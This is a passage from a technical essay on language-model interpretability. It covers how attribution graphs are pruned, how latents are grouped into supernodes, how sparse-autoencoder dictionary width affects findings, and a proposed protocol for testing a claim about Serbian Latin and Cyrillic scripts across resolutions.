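3. Make a node for each active latent at each token, each token of the prompt, each reconstruction error and each likely output.
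4. Draw an edge from node s to each later node t that it affects directly. The edge has weight aₛwₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is how much one unit of it adds to the input of t.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that matter least to the output.

To prune, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node, along paths of any length, is

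B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They rank nodes by influence on the output and, by default, keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of it. For one prompt, about a made-up acronym, the choice of threshold had these effects:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and latents in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes. The measure gives more weight to more influential nodes.

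These graphs leave a lot out. Without the error correction in step 2, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million latents, and report that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

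### Supernodes

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge nodes with similar roles into supernodes, usually by hand. When the 18-layer model abbreviates the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" to "NDAG", three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three latents have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit. They tried clustering latents automatically by decoder direction or by edges, but neither method produced all the groups they needed.

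The best-known example of supernodes comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Before running any interventions, they sorted the latents into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

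This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The evidence applies to the group of Texas latents as a whole and doesn't show that any particular one is necessary.

Splitting also affects comparisons between prompts. Two prompts can use the same mechanism through different latents, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the amount of sharing they find as a lower bound.

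### One latent becomes three

Suppose a small dictionary has a "Texas" latent that adds 0.6 to the model's score for "Austin" and a "capital" latent that adds 0.4. In a larger dictionary, the Texas latent splits into three, which are all active on this prompt and add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The analyst prunes every latent with an effect below 0.25.

| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
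| Texas latents before pruning | 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Texas latents after pruning | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total Texas effect before pruning | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total Texas effect after pruning | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Most important latent | Texas | Capital |

The list of important latents has changed even though the model is the same. An analyst with only the large dictionary would rank "capital" above "Texas" and miss half of the Texas effect. Grouping the Texas latents before pruning gives a Texas effect of 0.6 with either dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues' edges between supernodes have the same property because they sum the effects of the source group's members.

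Researchers usually prune the graph before grouping latents, because an unpruned graph is too large to group by hand. Keeping a fixed share of the total influence does less damage than using a fixed cutoff, because if every latent split equally, the graph would just have more nodes. But if only some latents split, their fragments rank lower and are pruned first, so the graph understates the concepts that have split most.

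### When effects do not add up

Effects on a node's input add exactly in an attribution graph because step 2 removes most of the ways latents could interact. In the real model, the effect of removing a group can be larger or smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects.

Suppose the three Texas latents contribute 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the input of a later latent, which passes on its input if the input is above 0.35 and otherwise stays off. With all three active, the later latent's activation is 0.6. Removing the first leaves an input of 0.3, which turns the later latent off and so lowers its activation by 0.6. Removing only the second lowers it by 0.2, and removing only the third lowers it by 0.1. These separate effects add up to 0.9, but removing all three together lowers the activation by only 0.6.

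Testing latents one at a time can also underestimate their combined effect. If the later part of the model stops responding to further increases once its input reaches 0.3, removing any one of the three latents changes nothing, because the other two still supply at least 0.3. Someone who ran only these tests would conclude that none of the latents matters, even though removing all three has an effect of 0.3.

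The graph's predictions hold up moderately well in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a latent's influence on a later latent in the graph and its actual effect on that latent. In a broader test, the predicted direction of a change was fairly accurate one layer later, but errors built up over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on the direction of the change and considerably worse on its size. To find a group's effect, an analyst should therefore change all its members together and measure the result.

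Adding effects can also give the wrong total when latents never fire together. Suppose each Texas latent has an effect of 0.6 when it fires, but one fires on half of the prompts, another on a third and the last on a sixth, with no overlap. Their average effects over all the prompts are again 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which correctly add up to 0.6. But if the analyst averages each latent's effect only over the prompts where it fires, the sum is 1.8, even though the total effect on every prompt is 0.6. Pruning each prompt's graph at 0.25 always keeps the active Texas latent, while pruning the averages over all prompts at 0.25 keeps only one of the three.

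Whether latents fire together also determines when their group should count as active. Zhang and colleagues define a unit that is active only when all its members are. This works for "blue" and "square", which together pick out blue squares. A unit made of fragments that never fire together would never be active under this definition, so that kind of group should count as active when any member is.

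### Automatic grouping

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups individual MLP neurons by their function, though the method would also work for latents. For each pair of neurons on each prompt, it calculates how similarly they depend on the prompt's tokens, a, and how similarly they affect the likely outputs, b. The overall similarity is 2ab/(a + b), with negative values of a or b set to zero. Two neurons that respond to the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions therefore have a similarity of zero, whereas a simple average of, say, a = 0.9 and b = −0.5 would be 0.2.

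With 16 groups, only 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 14.4% for k-means clustering. But the researchers estimated these effects from gradients and chose the number of groups by hand.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model to describe each latent in an attribution graph of Gemma 2 2B and then group the latents by their descriptions. This costs between a few cents and about 60 cents per graph, while a person might need an hour or two to do the same work.

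To check the groups, a language model tried to pick out the one latent description, among ten, that belonged to a given group. It succeeded for 81% of the automatic groups made from the 50 most influential latents, compared with 67% for groups made by people. This test favours the automatic groups because a language model had formed them from such descriptions. When the task was to pick out the texts that activate a group's members, the score was 82% for both kinds.

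Their causal test is more informative. The method found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. On arithmetic, though, the groups' labels were too coarse to describe how the model does the calculation.

### The same computation in different units

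The number of steps in a graph can depend on the dictionary. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. In the graph made with the cross-layer transcoder, latents at layer 1 replaced the chain. This second graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, as the first does. That reinforcement may be part of how the model works.

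Groups seem to be more stable than individual units. Arora and colleagues studied the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B and also found groups for the location and the capital. Removing the location group, which they labelled "Dallas Texas", cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Lindsey and colleagues, however, had separate groups for the city and the state. A combined group can show that location matters, but not that the model infers Texas from Dallas before it answers.

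When Patel and colleagues grouped all the latents in each of 15 graphs instead of the top 50, the average number of latents in groups rose from 27 to 208, but the average number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. Part of this stability arises because they instructed the language model to create new groups only rarely after the first 50 latents. They also ran the method on graphs made from neurons, which they call a first step towards comparing different kinds of unit. Testing the effect of dictionary size would require graphs of the same prompts from dictionaries of several sizes, with the groups' effects measured in the model itself.

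### What makes a grouping legitimate

A causal claim can treat a group of latents as one unit if its members have similar effects under intervention, but a shared label doesn't guarantee that. Lindsey and colleagues found a latent that activates just before the model is likely to say "Austin" but makes that word less likely. Grouping latents by the texts that activate them would probably put this one with the "say Austin" latents, whose effect it would partly cancel.

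Arora and colleagues' study of a prompt that can get Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills shows how misleading labels can be. Without any intervention, 28% of replies were harmful. They then removed or doubled the activity of whole groups of neurons:

| Label of the group | Harmful replies when removed | When doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "Pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
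| "Unsafe pill advice framing" | 56% | 38% |

Only the first group behaves as its label suggests. Each figure comes from just 50 replies, but the differences after removal are too large to be due to chance. An analyst who merged the two "safety" groups because of their labels would combine neurons whose removal has opposite effects.

Latents with different labels can also belong in the same group. Ameisen and colleagues' "Michael Jordan" group includes a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy", because it played a relevant role on that prompt.

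Most published tests change a whole group at once, which can't show that its members act alike. If one Texas latent produced the entire effect and nine others had none, suppressing all ten would still give the expected result. A better test changes each member separately and compares the effects on all the likely outputs. The analyst can also check whether members can replace each other. In the example with effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, removing the weakest latent and raising the strongest by a third should leave the score for "Austin" unchanged, because the group still adds 0.6 to it, and other outputs should hardly change.

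It also helps to compare the group with latents chosen without regard to meaning. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each group with the most influential nodes in the graph, taking just enough of them to equal the group's total influence. If changing those nodes has the same effect, the result depends on the influence of the group's members, not on the concept they are supposed to share.

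Latents in a group that act alike on one prompt may act differently on another. One latent in the Texas group responds to the state's law and government. That narrower focus doesn't matter for a question about Dallas, but on a prompt about Texas courts, the latent might act more like latents for law. The analyst would need to test the group again before using it on that prompt.

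## Choosing a resolution and repeating the analysis at others

An analyst who knows that findings depend on the dictionary can look for a principled reason to prefer one resolution, or repeat the analysis at several. Geographers do both with their zones, and SAE researchers have begun to do the same.

### Training nested dictionaries together

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionary sizes at once. The one that Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used has 32,768 latents in a fixed order. The first 128 must give a rough reconstruction on their own. So must the first 512, the first 2,048 and the first 8,192, and then the whole dictionary. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty, the loss is a sum of errors:

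loss = ‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₃₂₇₆₈‖²

where x̂₁₂₈ uses only the first 128 latents, and so on.

The earlier example of labradors and poodles shows what this does. Suppose the two breeds are equally common, and the SAE has three latents and must also reconstruct as well as it can with the first one alone. Ignoring shrinkage, the options are:

| Latents, in order | Average squared error, first latent only | Error, all three | Average L1 penalty, before weighting by λ |
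|---|---|---|---|
| One for each breed, third unused | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| "Dog", "labrador", "poodle" | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| "Dog" plus half of each breed, then two corrections | 0.5 | 0 | 1.93 |

An ordinary SAE learns the first dictionary, in which no latent covers all dogs. The Matryoshka loss favours the third as long as λ is below about 0.97. Its general latent fires on every dog, which removes absorption. But this latent also adds half of "labrador" and half of "poodle" to every dog's reconstruction, so each later latent has to add half of one breed and subtract half of the other. This mixing is hedging, and it fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but hedge more. The third dictionary also uses two active latents per dog, while the first uses one. At a fixed L0, that leaves fewer active latents for everything else in the text, so reconstruction will usually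 be worse.

The gains on real models are still substantial, since absorption rose only slightly with width when Karvonen and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs.

Nesting also makes scale easier to study because moving from the first 128 latents to the first 512 adds latents without changing the existing ones, unlike training a new, larger SAE. But the analyst still chooses the nested sizes, and a latent's place in the order is only a rough guide to how broad it is. On the 200 sentences that Lepori and colleagues used, 45 of the first 128 latents fired on at least 50 sentences, but so did 37 of the last 24,576.

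### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. Imagine sending an activation vector to someone who already has the dictionary. The message must say which latents are active and how strongly. Picking out one latent among m takes log₂ m bits and giving its activation takes B bits, so the message needs at most about

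L0 × (B + log₂ m)

bits. If B is 7, each active latent costs 21 bits in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 22 bits in one twice as large. Doubling the dictionary therefore shortens the description only if L0 can fall by more than 4.5% with no increase in error, for example from 65 to 62. Minimising L0 alone has no such brake, and leads to ever larger dictionaries.

By this formula, a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the model's 768 activations directly would take 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ m instead of adding it. Adding gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE's description is still the shortest of the three, but it beats the extreme dictionary by much less than the paper suggests,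 and the SAE's reconstruction is only approximate.

The formula also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. This is harmless when the dictionary is small compared with the data. But a dictionary that listed 500 million training tokens would need only 36 bits per token, far fewer than the real SAE. To rule out such a dictionary, the analyst has to count its length or measure the error on new text.

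Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error, rounded each activation to about 5 bits, and compared the description lengths. Narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small, dot-like pieces of digits. Wide dictionaries with few active latents learned nearly whole digits that resembled particular images. A dictionary in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging because we already know that people write digits in strokes, but we have no comparable answer to check against for a language model.

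Description length also penalises some splitting that L0 rewards. Suppose "blue" and "square" are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "blue only", "square only" and "blue square". Counting just the bits needed to say which latents are on:

| Inputs with both | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
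|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The three-latent dictionary has the lower L0 in both cases, but the shorter description only when blue things are usually square.

The criterion doesn't prevent absorption in an ordinary SAE. If 10% of inputs contain a dog and half of those dogs are labradors, encoding a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent takes 0.76 bits. If the "dog" latent doesn't fire on labradors, it takes 0.573 bits. A "dog" latent that fires on all dogs gives a shorter description only if the code includes the "labrador" latent just when "dog" is active, which takes 0.569 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building SAEs with this kind of tree structure.

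Choosing a width this way requires training SAEs at a range of widths, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. The chosen width also depends on how much error the analyst allows. An error limit may be easier to justify than a number of latents, particularly if error is measured by how much the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions.

### Using what the network supplies

Another option is to limit the dictionary to the directions that most affect the network's later computation. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues estimated how small changes to the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 2B affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and kept the 1,536 of 2,304 directions with the largest effects. On SAEBench, activations restricted to these directions did better than the full activations. Training an SAE on the restricted activations helped slightly when very few latents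 could be used, and not otherwise. The restriction is a reasonable way to decide what a dictionary should describe, but it doesn't determine how many latents to use. It could also discard a direction that matters a lot in rare contexts but very little on average.

Neurons are part of the network itself. An MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, so a neuron is a step in the model's computation in a way that an SAE latent is not. The analyst doesn't choose how many neurons there are, and neuron 500 is the same neuron for everyone who studies the model, whatever seed they use to train an SAE.

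Researchers abandoned individual neurons as the unit of analysis mainly because many are polysemantic, but recent work has reopened the question. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they use the neurons to trace circuits.

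These results weaken the case for always training an SAE on an MLP, but they don't make neurons canonical units. A circuit can involve few neurons on each prompt even if those neurons do different things on different prompts. Whether a neuron has a single function also depends on how broadly someone describes it. If a neuron fires on contracts and on medical reports, an analyst could say it detects two kinds of text or just one, professional writing. If a concept involves 20 neurons, the analyst still has to group them. And a model's designers choose the number of neurons without knowing which processes people will later want to study.

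Neurons also cover only part of a transformer. The residual stream has no special axes, and attention needs a separate method. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts that researchers will not settle on a single tool. He expects them to study the residual stream with a method that finds subspaces, and attention by decomposing the model's weights. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already.

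### Published checks at other resolutions

None of these principles yet determines a single resolution for a whole model, so it matters how much a finding changes across several resolutions. Some recent applied studies have checked this for part of their results.

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and Serbian, and recorded which latents were active on the last token. Each Serbian sentence was run in both Latin and Cyrillic script, which software can convert between without loss. The overlap between two texts is the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. It averaged 0.73 when only the script differed, 0.63 when only the wording differed, and 0.50 when only the language differed. It was 0.39 between English sentences and Russian paraphrases, which shared only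 their meaning, and 0.13 between unrelated sentences.

These figures come from dictionaries of 16,384 latents with an L0 between 10 and 20. With 262,144 latents, every overlap was lower but the order stayed the same. The order also held at a higher L0, in smaller Gemma models, and in Llama 3.1 8B with a different type of SAE. So the ranking of script, wording, language and meaning is well supported, but an overlap value such as 0.39 applies only to the dictionary it was measured in.

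Karne's check on pooling is harder to interpret. The order held with the mean over tokens, although the results were erratic across layers. With the maximum, the overlaps were all close to 1. Pooling the latents' activations would have given the same set of active latents with either method, because a latent's mean and maximum are both above zero whenever it fires on any token. Karne therefore probably pooled the residual stream vectors before passing them to the SAE, which had been trained on vectors from single tokens. The poor result with the maximum may be better evidence about this unusual input than about pooling latents.

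Karne did not repeat the paper's main finding, which is about labels, at another width or L0. At layer 53, latents with labels about content, chosen because they fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, missed a reworded English sentence 7.3% of the time. They missed Serbian in the Latin script 25.6% of the time and in Cyrillic 34.6%. Since latents in larger dictionaries tend to be less sensitive, these rates could easily change with width. The rates also overstate how often labels fail, because in a sample of 60 misses, the concept in the label was at least partly present in the sentence only 58% of the time.

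Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. The raw vectors hardly changed direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The lists of latent activations changed much more, especially at layer 22, where the similarity fell as low as 0.557. This contrast appeared with dictionaries of 16,384, 65,536 and 262,144 latents.

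Chopra then looked for the latents that most often switched on or off along the main directions of change, and had a language model sort them by label. "Collateral" latents were those with no apparent connection to anything the fine-tuning might teach. Their share at layer 22 depended on the width:

| Fine-tuning task | 16,384 latents | 65,536 | 262,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 3 of 20 |
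| Logical inference | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Tool use | 17 of 40 | 13 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Only the drop for tool use is too large to attribute to chance, and layer 7 showed no consistent trend. Chopra suggests that larger dictionaries separate concepts better, which is plausible, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

Some of the agreement across widths in this study was unavoidable. Chopra reports that, for all three dictionaries, one direction accounts for most of the change at layer 7 and much less at layer 22. The calculation uses only the raw activations, so a given direction gets the same figure with any dictionary. Chopra also reports that training the model to refuse harmful requests affects 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, unlike the other tasks. The method lists ten latents for each direction it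 flags as unusual, so these numbers show that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how many latents changed.

Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) found in *Med-SegLens* that a middle-sized dictionary worked best. They trained models to outline tumours in brain scans from different groups of patients, then trained SAEs on each model. Dictionaries with 8 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions had broad latents that were hard to interpret, while those with 32 times as many had many dead latents. They used 16 times as many for all their main results, including the finding that 58.9% of latents matched between the models for adults and children, compared with 43.2% between the models for adults and for patients in sub-Saharan Africa.

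Good reconstruction and few dead latents at the middle size don't show that these percentages would be similar at the other two sizes. The comparison also needs a baseline of two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same model, because even those would not match completely. The sub-Saharan dataset had only 60 scans, compared with 99 for children and 1,251 for adults, so a shortage of training data could partly explain the lower figure.

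Lepori and colleagues compared resolutions within a single Matryoshka SAE by using its latents to predict brain activity in eight people listening to 200 sentences. A regression limited to the first 128 latents predicted activity in the brain's language areas better than one that could choose from the other 32,640. The earliest latents also predicted best in a separate dataset of people listening to stories.

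This suggests that brain scans mostly reflect broad properties of language, but the method favours that result in two ways. With only 200 sentences, it is easier to find the right predictors among 128 candidates than among 32,640. Lepori and colleagues also averaged each latent over all the tokens in a sentence, which dilutes the signal from a latent that fires on only one word. A fairer test would compare the first 128 latents with 128 later ones that fire about as often.

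| Study | Settings for the main results | What the check varied | What it did not vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | 16,384 latents, low L0, last token | Width, L0, pooling and model, for overlaps | Width and L0, for label failures |
| Chopra | 262,144 latents, medium L0 | Width | L0 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 16 latents per dimension, k = 32 | Width, for reconstruction and dead latents | Width, for matches between groups of patients |
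| Lepori and colleagues | Matryoshka SAE, layer 12, mean over tokens | Which nested group of latents, and the brain data | The nested sizes and the pooling |

None of the four papers reports repeating its main result with SAEs trained from different seeds. Most of the checks are in appendices, so the main text gives a number from one dictionary and perhaps a statement that the pattern is robust. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues varied more in their main experiments, training SAEs at two widths and five values of k on each of two layers and comparing them with older SAEs trained on about the same amount of text.

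### A protocol for one claim

Karne's result on the two Serbian scripts would be a good subject for a fuller check. Karne claims that latents in Gemma 3 27B that respond to a sentence in both English and Russian miss it more often in Serbian Cyrillic than in Serbian Latin, and that the gap grows with depth. In the original dictionaries, the ratio of the Cyrillic miss rate to the Latin miss rate was 1.02 at layer 16 and 1.35 at layer 53.

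The analyst should first decide which numbers to compare. The report should give both miss rates as well as their ratio, because a larger dictionary may miss more of everything, and the ratio would then change even if the gap between the rates did not. For example, if the miss rate for Latin rose from 25.6% to 50% and the gap stayed at 9 percentage points, the ratio would fall from 1.35 to 1.18.

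The analyst then varies the following:

1. **Width and sparsity.** Use 16,384 and 262,144 latents, each with an L0 of about 10 and about 100. These four settings help to separate the number of latents from their breadth. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 10, the average latent fires on 0.06% of tokens, and with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 100, on 0.04%. A large difference between those two settings is more likely to come from width than from breadth.
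2. **Seed.** Train five SAEs at each setting for layer 53, which makes 20 dictionaries.
3. **Layer.** Use one SAE at each setting for layers 16, 31 and 40, which adds 12.
4. **Pooling.** Count a latent as active if it fires on the last token, then if it fires on any token, then if its mean activation exceeds a fixed cutoff. Pool the latent activations, not the residual stream vectors. The Cyrillic sentences average 45.0 tokens and the Latin ones 39.5, so counting any token gives latents more chances to fire on Cyrillic. A gap that persists under this rule is therefore stronger evidence.

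The analyst can select latents separately in each of these dictionaries by the same rule, keeping those that fire on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, so there is no need to match latents between dictionaries. This claim also doesn't require labels for the latents in the 32 dictionaries. Karne originally removed latents whose labels were about spelling or a particular language, but keeping them made no significant difference to the ratio. A claim about how well labels work would need labels for at least one dictionary at each of the four settings.

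To see whether any gap comes from the SAEs or from the model, the analyst could train a linear probe to detect sport in English and Russian sentences, then test it on both Serbian scripts. Equal accuracy on the two scripts would suggest that the gap comes from the SAEs.

The report should include a table with a row for every combination of width, L0, layer and pooling. Rows for layer 53 should give the average and range across seeds. Every row should also give the number of latents that passed the selection rule, since a ratio based on 40 latents is much less reliable than one based on 900.

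The analyst should also write down in advance what would count as failure:

- The claim that latents miss Cyrillic more often fails if the average ratio across seeds is 1 or less at any of the four settings for layer 53, using the last token. If the average is above 1 but some seeds are below it, the result at that setting is undecided.
- The figure of 1.35 fails as a general estimate if the averages for the four settings differ by more than the seeds do within a setting. Averages of 1.35, 1.30, 1.20 and 1.12, with seeds varying by about 0.03, would support the direction of the effect but not its size.
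- The claim about depth fails if the ratio at layer 53 is no higher than at layer 16 at any of the four settings.
- If the gap disappears when the analyst counts any token, the claim holds only for the last token and should say so.

If the confidence interval includes 1 in only one dictionary, that would not count as a failure, because a small change in the estimate can cause it. A failure at only one setting still belongs in the main text next to the claim. For example, the ratio might fall to 1 only with 262,144 latents and an L0 of 10, where the average latent fires on about one token in 26,000. The claim could still hold for broader latents, but a reader who wants to monitor the model with very narrow ones would need to know about the exception.
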